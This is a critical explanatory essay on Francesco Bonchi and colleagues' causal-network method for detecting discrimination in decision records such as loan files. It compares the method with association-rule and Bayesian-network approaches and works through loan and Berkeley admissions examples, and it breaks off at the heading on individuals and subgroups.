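# Francesco Bonchi's causal method for finding discrimination in records of past decisions

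## The task, and the association rules the method set out to replace

Discrimination discovery is a branch of data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets. An analyst searches a table of past decisions, such as a bank's decisions on loan applications, for patterns that anti-discrimination law may forbid. Each row, called a decision record, contains one person's attributes and the decision about that person. The analyst specifies the protected groups, which the law shields from discrimination, such as women or an ethnic minority, and sets a criterion for unlawful treatment. The output is a list of groups and contexts in which the criterion holds, such as older women applying for car loans.

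Discrimination discovery only examines past decisions, whether they came from loan officers, software or both. Making a new algorithm fair is a different task, which the conference tutorial *Algorithmic Bias* (Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo, 2016) covers separately as fairness-aware data mining.

*Exposing the probabilistic causal structure of discrimination* (2017), by Francesco Bonchi, Sara Hajian, Bud Mishra and Daniele Ramazzotti, proposed a causal method for discovering discrimination. A first version appeared in October 2015, and the journal article went online on 23 January 2017. Bonchi was then a data-mining researcher at the ISI Foundation in Turin. Mishra worked at New York University, Ramazzotti at the University of Milano-Bicocca, and Hajian at Eurecat, a technology center in Barcelona. Ramazzotti's thesis, *A Model of Selective Advantage* (2016), is mainly about how cancers evolve,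 but one chapter presents the discrimination method.

### The legal concepts

Direct discrimination means treating a person less favorably than someone in a comparable situation because of sex, race or another forbidden ground. Indirect discrimination means using a criterion that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, give the example of the American case Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for unskilled work that did not call for literacy, and this excluded most black applicants. Another example is redlining, in which a lender turns down applicants from certain neighborhoods where most residents belong to one minority, which can happen even if the lender's records do not include race.

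Group discrimination is a gap between a protected group's outcomes and everyone else's. Individual discrimination is a gap in outcomes between people with similar qualifications. It can exist even when the group gap is zero, for instance if an employer rejects the best-qualified women but hires enough less-qualified women to equalize the hiring rates.

Some gaps are lawful. A film company may require a man for a male role, and a haulage firm may require a truck-driving license even though fewer women hold one. Bonchi and colleagues use the term "genuine requirement" for the part of a gap that such grounds can explain. Favoritism, the opposite of discrimination, is better treatment of some people for reasons unrelated to merit, business need or a policy of affirmative action.

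### The four-cell table

Most measures of group discrimination start from a table with four cells. Suppose a bank has handled 1,000 applications, 200 of them from a protected group:

| | Refused | Granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| All applicants | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The bank refused 40 percent of the protected group and 20 percent of everyone else. The risk difference is the first share minus the second, which is 0.20 here. Its margin of error depends on the size of the groups. The usual formula, which Romei and Ruggieri give, produces a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.27. With a tenth as many applications and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.43. It would then include zero, so the gap could be due to chance.

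Other measures use the same cells. British law mentions the risk difference, according to Romei and Ruggieri. The EU Court of Justice has paid more attention to the ratio of refusal rates (here 2), and American courts mainly to the ratio of acceptance rates (here 0.60/0.80 = 0.75). The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule treats an acceptance ratio below 0.8 as initial evidence of indirect discrimination, so this bank would fail the test. Raghavan and Kim object, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices while missing others that deserve scrutiny.

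### How the association rules work

A single table covers only one comparison, and Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini of the University of Pisa wanted to search all the comparisons that a dataset allows. In *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), they started from the observation that deleting the protected attributes does not guarantee fair decisions, because the remaining attributes, combined with outside knowledge, can stand in for them.

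Earlier methods used association rules, which are statements of the form "if these attributes, then this outcome", such as "if the applicant lives in New York and is black, then the bank refuses credit". A rule's support is the share of all records that match both sides. Its confidence is the share of records matching the "if" side that also match the "then" side.

Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, set out the full procedure in 2010 and ran it on the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 bank customers classed as good or bad credit risks. The analyst first lists the attribute values that may mark a protected group. For the German data they listed women who were not single, people over about 52, foreign workers, and people who were unemployed or were unskilled non-residents. A mining algorithm then finds every combination of attribute values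 with at least a minimum support, and each combination that includes a decision becomes a rule. The program splits the "if" side into a protected part A and a remaining context B. With C for the decision, it computes the extended lift:

extended lift = confidence(A, B → C) / confidence(B → C)

In their New York illustration, 25 percent of all applicants in the city get the bad credit class, but 75 percent of black applicants do. The extended lift is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The analyst sets a threshold, α, based on how much lift the law allows. Any rule with a lift of at least α counts as discriminatory, including this one if α = 3.

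When the decision has only two values, the program has to check both. In the German data, non-single women who wanted a used car and had no checking account got the good class 84.6 percent of the time, against 96.3 percent for everyone in that context, a lift of 0.88, which looks harmless. But they got the bad class 15.4 percent of the time, against 3.7 percent for everyone in that context, a lift of 4.15.

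The last step is to rank the rules. In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini do this by a measure from the four-cell table, such as the risk difference, because an analyst has time to examine only the top few. The choice of measure matters a good deal, since different measures can rank the same cases very differently.

Detecting indirect discrimination also requires what Ruggieri and colleagues call background rules. Suppose the bank's records don't include race, but 95 percent of applicants from neighborhood 10451 get the bad class. According to census data, 80 percent of the people there are black. Out of 100 applicants, then, 80 are black and only 5 avoid the bad class. Even if all 5 are black, the other 75 black applicants get the bad class, which is 93.75 percent of the 80. Dividing that by the city's 25 percent gives an extended lift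 of at least 3.75.

The neighborhood case is easy because the protected group consists, by definition, of residents of that neighborhood. In general, the analyst needs to know what share of each group belongs to the other. Ruggieri and colleagues tested this by hiding the protected attributes in the German data. In one narrow context, 16.7 percent of people under about 30 were in the bad class, against 2.7 percent overall. Of those young people, 95 percent were non-single women, and at least 70 percent of the non-single women were young. From these figures, the researchers inferred a lift of at least 3.19 for non-single women. The true figure was 3.37. If the analyst can say only that 90 percent of the young people were non-single women, the guaranteed lift drops to 1.93.

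A loan officer or a judge can read an association rule without any training in statistics, and can check the records behind it. Rules can also reveal patterns in small groups that an overall comparison would miss. A bank may treat men and women alike overall and still refuse nearly every older woman who wants a car loan. Of the 18 people in the German data who had large savings and had held their jobs for one to four years, two were in the bad credit class, and both were over 52.

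Another rule in the same data has an extended lift of 6.06, but its support is only 0.3 percent of the 1,000 records, or three women. They were the only older, non-single women who wanted a used car, and all three had the bad class, compared with 16.5 percent of all used-car applicants.

### The case against rules

Bonchi and colleagues object mainly that association rules measure correlation, whereas discrimination is causal. A plaintiff has to connect the outcome to the protected characteristic, which raises a counterfactual question that the extended lift does not answer: what would have happened to this applicant had she been a man? Romei and Ruggieri cite a 1996 American employment ruling, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, that puts the central question in much the same terms.

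The complaint is a little hard on the inventors of the rule methods, who did not claim to have proof. Pedreschi, Turini and Ruggieri (2010), in *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination*, offer their results as prima facie evidence, which in law means evidence that suffices unless the other side rebuts it. Romei and Ruggieri report that courts generally treat statistics this way, and that the defendant may then answer with a justification. A correlation may be enough for an analyst deciding which files to pull, but not for someone who wants to explain why the gap exists.

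A correlation can mislead because of a confounder, a factor that influences two others and so makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Bonchi and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a bank lawfully refuses loans to people with low incomes, and the women in its records happen to have low incomes, perhaps because of how the data was collected. Sex and refusal then correlate, and a rule linking them will have a high lift, although sex played no part in the decisions.

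Suppose instead that being female lowered those incomes. Income is then a mediator, a factor on the causal path from group membership to the decision, and Bonchi and colleagues want to detect this case as discrimination. Yet when they define genuine requirement, they give the low salaries of most of the women as an example of a lawful explanation. The two passages are compatible only if someone first decides whether income is an acceptable ground for refusal in the particular case, which is a legal judgment that no method can derive from the records.

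Simpson's paradox is a related problem: a gap in the whole population can vanish or reverse when the analyst splits the population into parts. For example, a bank might refuse 10 percent of applications for car loans and 50 percent for business loans, with the same rates for men and women. Of 100 women, 20 ask for car loans and 80 for business loans; of 100 men, 80 ask for car loans and 20 for business loans. The bank refuses 42 women and 18 men, a risk difference of 0.24, but the difference within each kind of loan is zero. (Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 are the famous real case.) Rule mining would produce a rule for women overall, with a lift of 1.4, and rules for women within each kind of loan, with a lift of 1, but it has no principle for choosing between them.

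Another problem is the number of rules, which can grow exponentially with the number of attribute values. Ruggieri and colleagues extracted 1.45 million rules with a protected attribute from the 1,000 German records at a minimum support of 1 percent, and 20 million at 0.3 percent. Extracting and checking the larger set took a tolerable eleven minutes or so, excluding the initial search for frequent combinations. Interpreting the rules is harder, partly because many of the 20 million, drawn from only 1,000 people, will show a large lift by chance. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) add tests of statistical significance to their measures in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*. These help with any one rule, but a test designed for a single comparison will still pass many chance results when an analyst applies it millions of times. Raising the minimum support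 reduces the number of rules but also removes the small local contexts that made the rules attractive.

Bonchi and colleagues also object that earlier methods each usually handled one type of discrimination. Luong and colleagues studied individual discrimination by comparing a refused applicant with the most similar people inside and outside the protected group, while Žliobaitė and colleagues worked on genuine requirement. The objection is a fair description of the field but a less fair one of the Pisa group. By 2010 Pedreschi and colleagues had already modeled direct and indirect discrimination, affirmative action, favoritism and the defendant's counterarguments within one framework of rules.

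### Bayesian networks and the direction of arrows

In *Combating discrimination using Bayesian networks*, Mancuhan and Clifton (2014) proposed Bayesian networks as an alternative to association rules, which they criticized for relating attributes to the decision while ignoring how the attributes depend on one another. A Bayesian network is a diagram of these dependences. Each node is a variable, arrows join some of the nodes without forming a loop, and each node has a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of values.

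Mancuhan and Clifton learn one network from all the attributes. They then make a copy without the protected attribute and its immediate neighbors, which they suspect are stand-ins for it. They flag a record if its probability of an unfavorable decision is above 50 percent in the full network and below 50 percent in the reduced one. In their toy example of ten car-insurance customers, the neighbor of gender is occupation, and the method flags two women in administrative jobs who had no accidents and paid high premiums.

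Bonchi and colleagues point out that the data do not justify reading the arrows of such a network as causes. For example, the only constraint in the chain A → B → C is that A and C are independent once B is known, and the reversed chain C → B → A has the same constraint. Suppose A occurs half the time, and B occurs in 80 percent of cases with A and 40 percent of cases without it. Then B occurs 60 percent of the time overall, and A is present in two-thirds of those cases. The probability that both occur is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 when calculated from A, and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 when calculated from B. The two calculations also agree for every other combination and for the second link, so both chains fit the records equally well, however many there are.

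This criticism mostly does not apply to Mancuhan and Clifton, because they treat an arrow as a sign of strong correlation and do not claim that it is causal. Their learning procedure starts from a naive Bayes network, in which the arrows run from the decision to the attributes, for example from an insurance premium to a customer's gender, which the premium plainly does not cause. The criticism does apply to anyone who hoped to get a causal account of discrimination simply by replacing association rules with an ordinary Bayesian network.

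Bonchi and colleagues therefore keep the Bayesian network but restrict which arrows it may contain, using the philosopher Patrick Suppes's theory of probabilistic causation. A cause must come before its effect, which settles the direction that the data leave open, and raise the effect's probability. They list this causal grounding as their first departure from earlier work. They also claim to provide a single framework for all the legal concepts above and to be the first in this field to use tools from social network analysis, such as random walks (random paths along the arrows). They say their method also needs less computation than rule mining.

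## Building the causal network from a table of decisions

Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, calls an event B a prima facie cause of an event A if B occurs earlier and A is more probable when B has occurred than overall. His example is inoculation against cholera. Of 818 people, 91.6 percent escaped the disease, compared with 98.9 percent of the 279 who had been inoculated, so inoculation is a prima facie cause of escaping it.

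A prima facie cause is spurious if some earlier circumstance accounts for its whole connection with the effect. A falling barometer comes before a storm and makes one more probable, but it adds no information if we already know that the air pressure has dropped. Suppes defines a genuine cause as a prima facie cause that is not spurious.

### The procedure

The program first replaces each attribute with a yes/no node for each of its values, so sex becomes two nodes, "woman" and "man". The analyst has to divide numerical attributes such as age into ranges beforehand. Bonchi and colleagues' main example is the Adult data, a public set of 48,842 census records whose 10 attributes produce 92 nodes. The "decision" in these data is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, an outcome that no single official decided.

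The records contain no dates, so the analyst has to rank the attributes in time. For the Adult data the ranking has four levels:

| Level | Attributes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Age, race, sex, native country |
| 2 | Education, marital status, relationship (such as husband or own child) |
| 3 | Occupation, work class (such as private or self-employed) |
| 4 | Income above or below $50,000 |

The program allows an arrow from u to v only if u's level is the same as v's or earlier, so the network can't show low income as a cause of being a woman. The ranking is an assumption and is sometimes debatable. For the German credit data, the researchers put a customer's job before credit history, although many people have a credit history older than their present job.

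Next comes the probability test. The program keeps the arrow from u to v only if

P(v | u) > P(v | not u)

that is, if v is more probable with u than without it. Suppes compares P(v | u) with the overall probability of v instead, but the two tests always agree.

Many of the remaining arrows are redundant, and the program prunes them with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a network for fitting the records and penalizes it for complexity:

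BIC score = LL − (ln s / 2) × d

LL is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the actual records. The number of records is s, and d is the number of parameters, the separate probabilities that the network's tables need. A yes/no node with no causes needs one parameter, one with a single cause needs two, and one with two causes needs four. With 1,000 records, each parameter adds ln(1,000)/2, or about 3.5, to the penalty. Anyone reimplementing the method should check this count, because *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022) describes d as the number of arrows, which makes the penalty smaller for nodes with several causes.

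Trying every possible network would take too long, so the program uses hill climbing. It starts with no arrows, then repeatedly picks a random network that differs from the current one by a single arrow and switches to it if its score is higher. It may only add arrows that passed the time and probability tests. It stops when no single change improves the score, or after a set number of tries. The search can end at a network that scores higher than any that differs from it by one arrow but is not the best overall, so it makes sense to run it several times and compare the results.

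Finally, each surviving arrow gets a weight:

W(u → v) = P(v | u) − P(v | not u)

In the Adult network, the arrow from "man" to "husband" has a weight of 0.604, because about 60 percent of the men are husbands and almost none of the women are. The network has 230 arrows, and building it took a few seconds on an ordinary laptop.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank has handled 1,000 loan applications, half of them from women. It refuses 60 percent of applicants with low incomes and 20 percent of the rest, whatever their sex:

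| | Low income | Refused | Other income | Refused | All refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 180 | 200 | 40 | 220 (44%) |
| Men | 150 | 90 | 350 | 70 | 160 (32%) |

The arrow from "woman" to "refused" passes the probability test, with a difference of 0.12. Added to an empty network, it improves the log-likelihood by about 7.7, against a penalty of 3.5, so the search may well add it early. But the arrow from "low income" to "refused" improves the log-likelihood by 86. Within each income level the bank refuses men and women at the same rate, so once the income arrow is in the network, the arrow from "woman" adds nothing to the log-likelihood. Keeping it would still require two extra parameters, for a penalty of 6.9, so the program deletes it.

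Two separate chains remain: woman → low income → refused, and man → other income → granted. Each has weights of 0.30 and 0.40.

If the bank hadn't recorded income, the arrow from "woman" to "refused" would still gain 7.7 and lose 3.5, but no other arrow could replace it, so it would stay, with a weight of 0.12. The bank's conduct is the same in both cases, but without the income column its income rule looks like direct discrimination, and an analyst can't tell from the network that a column is missing.

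Suppes recognized a version of this problem. He writes that in practice an analysis can always be refined further, and he suggests calling a cause genuine only relative to a given set of concepts. Similarly, an arrow in the network is direct only relative to the attributes in the table.

The number of records also matters. With the same percentages and no income column, the method keeps the arrow only if there are at least about 390 applications. At 1,000 records, one extra parameter has to improve the log-likelihood by 3.5, a stricter standard than the 1.9 required by the usual 5 percent significance test.

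An arrow can be deleted even when the cause is not spurious in Suppes's sense. In the example, income comes after sex, so it is a mediator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), a cause that works entirely through a later factor is still an indirect cause. The BIC does not distinguish a mediator from a true confounder, so the analyst has to look for a remaining path, such as the one through low income.

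Even that path can be misleading, because the program can't always determine whether being a woman lowered the applicants' incomes or is only correlated with low incomes in the records. Suppose well-paid women in the area mostly borrow elsewhere. The table could then be exactly the one above, although being a woman lowered nobody's income. The program would still draw the same arrow from "woman" to "low income", because being a woman comes before income and raises the probability of a low one, and no recorded attribute accounts for the link.

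### Errors in the arrows and weights

Suppes requires a cause to come strictly before its effect, but the program also accepts arrows within one level. The probability test can't determine the direction of these arrows, because if u makes v more probable, v also makes u more probable. Two opposite arrows would form a loop, so the network can keep at most one, and for an isolated pair both fit the records equally well. The choice then depends on chance or on the other arrows in the network. In the Adult data, sex and age share a level, so the program could treat being a man as a cause of being old. Splitting the levels more finely would help where the analyst knows the order.

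Some attributes also overlap in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of causation normally require a cause and its effect to be distinct, but being a man is part of what "husband" means. The 0.604 arrow therefore reflects a definition rather than a causal link, and the analyst would do better to drop one of the overlapping attributes.

Cutting numbers into ranges can create false arrows. Suppose the bank ignores sex and looks only at exact income, but the analyst's table has just "low" and "other", and the women in the low range earn much less than the men in it. The bank might then refuse 70 percent of those women and 40 percent of those men, with the other figures unchanged. The arrow from "woman" to "refused" now improves the log-likelihood by 18.6, which exceeds the penalty of 6.9, so the false arrow stays in the network.

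Another problem is that the weights are not adjusted for other causes. Suppose the bank in the original table favored men. It still refuses 60 percent of low-income women and 20 percent of other women, but only 50 and 10 percent of men in the same income groups. Overall, it now refuses 44 percent of women and 22 percent of men. The arrow from "woman" to "refused" is barely kept in the pruning, with a gain of 7.2 against a penalty of 6.9. Its weight is 0.22, although the difference in treatment is only 0.10 at each income level. The other 0.12 comes from the women's lower incomes, and the network counts it again on the path through "low income".

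I think the most serious weakness is the probability test itself, because a real cause can fail it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smokers who mostly live in the country. Smoking causes lung cancer, but if city air causes more, smokers may have less lung cancer overall than non-smokers.

The same can happen with loans. Suppose 10,000 people apply, half of them women, and this time the women are better off, with 1,000 of them on low incomes compared with 3,000 of the men. Among low-income applicants, the bank refuses 70 percent of women and 60 percent of men. Among the others, it refuses 30 percent of women and 20 percent of men. Women do worse at both income levels, but the bank refuses only 38 percent of them overall, compared with 44 percent of men. The arrow from "woman" to "refused" therefore fails the test, and no later step can restore it. The arrow from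 "man" to "refused" passes. It also survives the pruning, with a gain of about 52 against a penalty of 9.2, because sex helps to predict refusals once income is in the network. This remaining arrow points to discrimination against men.

Weinberger explains in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* how more recent causal models avoid this problem. An arrow in those models means only that one variable influences another. The analyst determines separately, from the data and after dealing with confounders, whether that influence raises or lowers the probability.

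### The guarantee and the origin in cancer research

Bonchi and colleagues sketch a proof that the program finds the correct network as the number of records grows without limit. They allow for random recording errors if the errors are uniform. They also assume that the time order is correct and complete, and that an effect with several causes occurs only when all of them have occurred.

The last assumption would be strange for loan refusals, because lenders often refuse people for a single reason. Under this assumption, if low income and a bad credit history both cause refusals, the bank would refuse only people who have both. If being a woman were a third cause, the bank would never refuse a man. The time order is also a problem, because a ranking that puts education and marital status on the same level is not complete.

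Without the all-causes assumption, and when the causes are independent of one another, the researchers promise only that the program will find part of the correct network, made up of the causal links that pass the probability test. It may miss causes, as in the example of the better-off women. This guarantee also does not protect against an unrecorded common cause.

The assumption makes more sense in cancer research, where the algorithm originated. Mishra co-supervised Ramazzotti's thesis, which develops two earlier algorithms, CAPRESE and CAPRI, for working out the order in which tumors accumulate mutations. Doctors can rarely follow one tumor over time, so the researchers compare single biopsies from many patients, with one row per patient, as a bank's table has one row per applicant. A mutation is either present or absent, which suits yes/no nodes, and some mutations plausibly take hold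 only after several others have.

### Learning the time order from the data

For analysts who can't rank the attributes, Bonchi and colleagues offer a variant that searches for the ranking too. It starts with a random ranking of the nodes and builds a network from it in the usual way. It then swaps two nodes in the ranking or moves one up or down a level, and builds another network, which replaces the old one if it has a higher BIC score.

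On the Adult data, the variant gave much the same results as the analyst's ranking. A group's discrimination score is the share of random walks from its node that reach the negative decision before the positive one. The same five groups had the highest scores under both methods, and the same five had the lowest. The score for women fell from 0.98 with the analyst's ranking to 0.941 with the variant, and the score for black people fell from 0.994 to 0.968. The largest change among the ten was for older people, whose score rose from 0.018 to 0.16.

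This agreement is reassuring about the scores on one dataset, but it doesn't show that the variant found the true order. The BIC often gives an arrow the same score in either direction. In the loan example, the absurd chain refused → low income → woman gets the same score as the correct one. The variant also ranks nodes separately, so it could place "woman" before a job and "man" after it. Anyone who knows that sex comes before income should give the program that order.

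### Suppes or Pearl

The best-known computational theory of causation is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's. Bonchi and colleagues chose Suppes's instead, partly because algorithms based on Pearl's theory can be intractable. Learning a Bayesian network is in general NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. But Bonchi and colleagues also point out that the difficulty goes away once the order of the variables is known, and users of Pearl's approach can supply an order too. Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues describe sorting variables into time tiers as a common way to help other algorithms.

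The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a guarantee of Pearl's for this situation. Given the time order, the true probabilities determine a unique causal graph if every combination of values is possible, there are no unrecorded common causes, and the graph meets two standard conditions linking arrows to statistical independence. The guarantee doesn't require that causes raise the probability of their effects, or that all of an effect's causes be present before it occurs. Much of the saving in computation therefore seems to come from the time order, which is not unique to Suppes.

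Pearl objects to theories like Suppes's because P(v | u) is the probability of v when u is observed, whereas causation concerns what would happen if someone brought u about. He writes the probability of v in that case as P(v | do(u)). For example, a storm is more probable when a barometer is falling, but pushing the needle down does not make a storm more likely.

Bonchi and colleagues reply that Pearl's criticism is "largely irrelevant in our context" because nobody can assign people a different sex or race, and so nobody can run randomized experiments on discrimination. They are right that sex and race can't be assigned, but researchers can still run some experiments, such as sending employers otherwise identical applications under randomly assigned names that suggest different races. Even if no experiments were possible, that wouldn't make Pearl's criticism irrelevant, because his framework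 doesn't require anyone to carry one out. As Weinberger explains, an analyst can measure an effect without intervening when the causal graph and the probabilities together determine it.

The bank that favors men refuses 56.7 percent of low-income applicants and 13.6 percent of the others, so the arrow from "low income" to "refused" has a weight of 0.43. Part of that weight arises because most low-income applicants are women, whom the bank refuses more often whatever their income. The difference is 0.40 among women and 0.40 among men, and this is the effect of low income itself. It can be calculated from the same table, without an experiment that changes anyone's income.

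Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, also rejects the slogan "no causation without manipulation". For him, sex is a cause because other things, such as height, respond to it, whether or not anyone can change a person's sex. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, by contrast, denies that states such as being black have causal effects of this kind. If Hernán is right, an arrow from "black" to "refused" is not causal in either Bonchi and colleagues' network or Pearl's.

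Bonchi and colleagues' stronger reply is that Pearl's approach is circular. Its calculations start from a causal graph, so they object that the analyst must already know much of what the analysis is supposed to discover. Neither method can tell a rule based on income from one based on sex if the bank never recorded income. An analyst could still use Bonchi's program to learn a graph, correct it by hand, and then calculate adjusted effects from it. Bonchi and colleagues say that adding counterfactuals to their framework is not straightforward, and they leave it to future work.

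## Scoring discrimination with random walks

The finished network may give a group several paths, some toward refusal and some toward approval. Bonchi and colleagues summarize these paths with random walks, each of which starts at the group's node and follows arrows until it reaches one of the two decisions. Their measures serve different legal concepts:

| Measure | Legal concept |
|---|---|
| Discrimination score | Group discrimination, direct or indirect |
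| One minus the discrimination score | Favoritism |
| Explained fraction | Genuine requirement |
| PageRank ratio | Discrimination against an individual or a subgroup |

### The discrimination score

At each node, the program picks the next arrow with a probability proportional to the arrow's weight. Suppose "woman" has arrows to "low income" (weight 0.30), "refused" (0.10) and "homeowner" (0.10). A walk from "woman" then goes to "low income" 60 percent of the time and to each of the others 20 percent of the time. If "low income" leads only to "refused" and "homeowner" only to "granted", 80 percent of the walks reach "refused" before "granted", so the discrimination score for women is 0.8.

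When a walk reaches a node with no outgoing arrows, the program restarts it from the group's node. If "homeowner" had no arrow to "granted", a fifth of the attempts would end there and restart. Every completed walk would then end in refusal, and the score would rise from 0.8 to 1. A group with no path to either decision has no score, because its walks would restart forever. "Foreign worker" in the German credit data is such a group, and Bonchi and colleagues conclude that their method detects no discrimination against foreign workers.

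Bonchi and his colleagues also report the average number of steps the walks take to reach each decision. In the first version of the example, it is 1.75 steps to refusal and 2 to approval. An average close to 1 means most walks use a direct arrow. But the average also depends on which columns the analyst's table includes. For the bank that judges applicants only by income, a walk from "woman" to "refused" takes two steps if the table includes income and one if it doesn't.

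A walk counts the same toward the score whichever path it takes, so the score does not separate direct from indirect discrimination. To detect redlining, the analyst starts the walks at the neighborhood's node instead of at a racial group's. As with association rules, the analyst needs outside information to know that the neighborhood stands in for race.

### The explained fraction

To measure genuine requirement, the analyst names an attribute that the law accepts as a ground for the decision. The explained fraction is the share of the group's walks to refusal that pass through that attribute. In the example, 60 of every 80 walks to refusal pass through low income, so the fraction is 0.75. A matching fraction for favoritism uses the walks that end in approval.

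The figure of 0.75 can differ greatly from the share of the gap that income accounts for. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank, half of them women, and 60 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men have low incomes. The bank refuses 30 percent of low-income women and 20 percent of other women, compared with 20 and 10 percent of men. Overall, it refuses 26 percent of women and 13 percent of men. Of this 13-point gap, 10 points come from the bank treating women worse at each income level and 3 from women's lower incomes, so income accounts for 23 percent of the gap.

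The network has an arrow of weight 0.13 from "woman" to "refused" and one of weight 0.30 from "woman" to "low income". The only arrow out of "low income" leads to "refused". The explained fraction is therefore 0.30/0.43, or 70 percent. This figure is too high because every walk that reaches "low income" goes on to "refused", even if income barely affects the bank's decisions. A defendant could use it to present most of the gap as lawful.

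### Berkeley admissions in 1973

The graduate admissions at Berkeley are the method's best-known test case. Bonchi and colleagues use 4,486 applications to six departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Men refused | Women admitted | Women refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 313 | 89 | 19 |
| B | 313 | 207 | 17 | 8 |
| C | 120 | 205 | 202 | 391 |
| D | 138 | 279 | 131 | 244 |
| E | 53 | 138 | 94 | 299 |
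| F | 22 | 351 | 24 | 317 |
| Total | 1,158 | 1,493 | 557 | 1,278 |

In the paper's data, the departments refused 69.6 percent of the women and 56.3 percent of the men, a risk difference of 0.133. But the paper wrongly lists 313 men as admitted to department B. The correct figure is 353, as in the standard copy of the data that comes with the statistics program R. The published arrow weights match the wrong figure, so the error was in the data used to calculate them, not only in the printed table. Correcting it lowers the men's refusal rate to 55.5 percent and raises the risk difference to 0.142, but doesn't change the direction of any arrow.

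Sex comes first in the time order, then department, then the decision. The arrows from "female" go to departments C, D, E and F, because women were more likely than men to apply there:

| Department | Weight from "female" | Share of walks | Weight to "refused" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.201 | 46% | 0.039 |
| D | 0.047 | 11% | 0.052 |
| E | 0.142 | 33% | 0.150 |
| F | 0.045 | 10% | 0.378 |

The weight for department C, for example, is the share of women who applied there (32.3 percent) minus the share of men (12.3 percent). Each department that "female" points to has a single outgoing arrow, to "refused". Every walk from "female" therefore reaches "refused" in two steps, and the discrimination score for women is 1. The arrows from "male" go to departments A and B, which lead only to "admitted", so the score for men is 0.

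Bonchi and colleagues do not report these scores. They report an explained fraction of 1 and conclude that the gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Their definition of the explained fraction covers one attribute value at a time, so getting 1 requires counting all the departments together. Department C alone would give 0.46.

The same network gives women the highest possible discrimination score and also clears the university of discrimination. Which result counts depends on whether the analyst accepts choice of department as a lawful ground. Accepting it may be reasonable if applicants just preferred certain subjects, but less so if some departments had a reputation for treating women badly. In Griggs v. Duke Power, the high-school diploma came between race and the decision in the same way, and the Supreme Court did not accept it as a justification.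 An analyst who had marked the diploma as lawful could have reached an explained fraction of 1 there too.

The network also leaves out the largest difference in treatment in the table. Department A admitted 82 percent of the women who applied and 62 percent of the men, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Department A appears in the network only on the men's path, as a department where applicants tend to get in. The network could not include an arrow from "female" to "admitted" because women had a lower admission rate overall. An analyst has to check the table to find out how a particular department treated women.

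Comparing the sexes within each department can also mislead. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) return to the statistician William Kruskal's objection to the original analysis, that something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, may affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Academic preparation could do the same. Suppose a department admits 60 percent of well-prepared men and 20 percent of other men, but only 40 percent of well-prepared women and no other women. If half of the men who apply are well prepared and all of the women are, it admits 40 percent of each sex, so the records would show equal treatment even though the department favors men at both levels of preparation.

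Bhadane and colleagues tested whether the Berkeley data can settle the question once such a hidden factor is possible. For each department, they calculated the share of all female applicants who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for men, and kept the larger. They did the same for applicants who were rejected, then added the two numbers. A total above 1 would prove that sex directly affected admission, provided that nothing unrecorded influenced both sex and the other variables. They found no total above 1 in a million simulated draws based on the data, and concluded that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable".

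The test could not have given any other result. The largest total is 0.32, for department C. Even if department C had refused every woman and admitted every man, its total would have been only 0.44, because fewer than a third of the women and fewer than an eighth of the men applied there. A pass therefore means that these three columns can neither prove nor rule out discrimination without an assumption about what is missing, so it is no evidence that the departments were fair. The explained fraction of 1 rests on the same assumption.

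### Why the scores are almost binary

Bonchi and colleagues call their measures "almost binary" and consider this a strength because the scores clearly separate discrimination from its absence. Much of this clarity comes from the probability test. If a bank refuses women more often than men, it necessarily approves them less often, so the node "woman" can have an arrow to "refused" but not to "granted", and "man" can have one only to "granted". If the table has no other attributes, the scores must be 1 and 0.

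The size of the gap in refusal rates doesn't affect the score as long as the arrow survives the pruning. With 100,000 applications, half of them from women, women get a score of 1 whether the bank refuses 21 percent of women and 20 percent of men, or 90 percent of women and 10 percent of men.

Adding attributes doesn't necessarily help, because each attribute value can have a direct arrow to only one of the two decisions. A score falls strictly between 0 and 1 only when a group's paths pass through nodes with arrows to different decisions, as in the example with low income and home ownership. At Berkeley, all four departments on the women's paths have arrows to the same decision. In the Adult data, 87.9 percent of black people and 74.8 percent of everyone else have incomes of $50,000 or less. The gap is 13 percentage points, about the same as at Berkeley, and the score for black people is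 0.994. A later test on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, also produced extreme scores.

The score is best read as showing which group was treated worse, not how much worse, and it can be wrong even about that. For example, the bank in the previous section treated women worse at both income levels, but its female applicants were better off, so women would score 0 and men would score 1. Anyone who reports a discrimination score should therefore also report the risk difference, both overall and within each category that might be a lawful ground.

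### Individuals and subgroups

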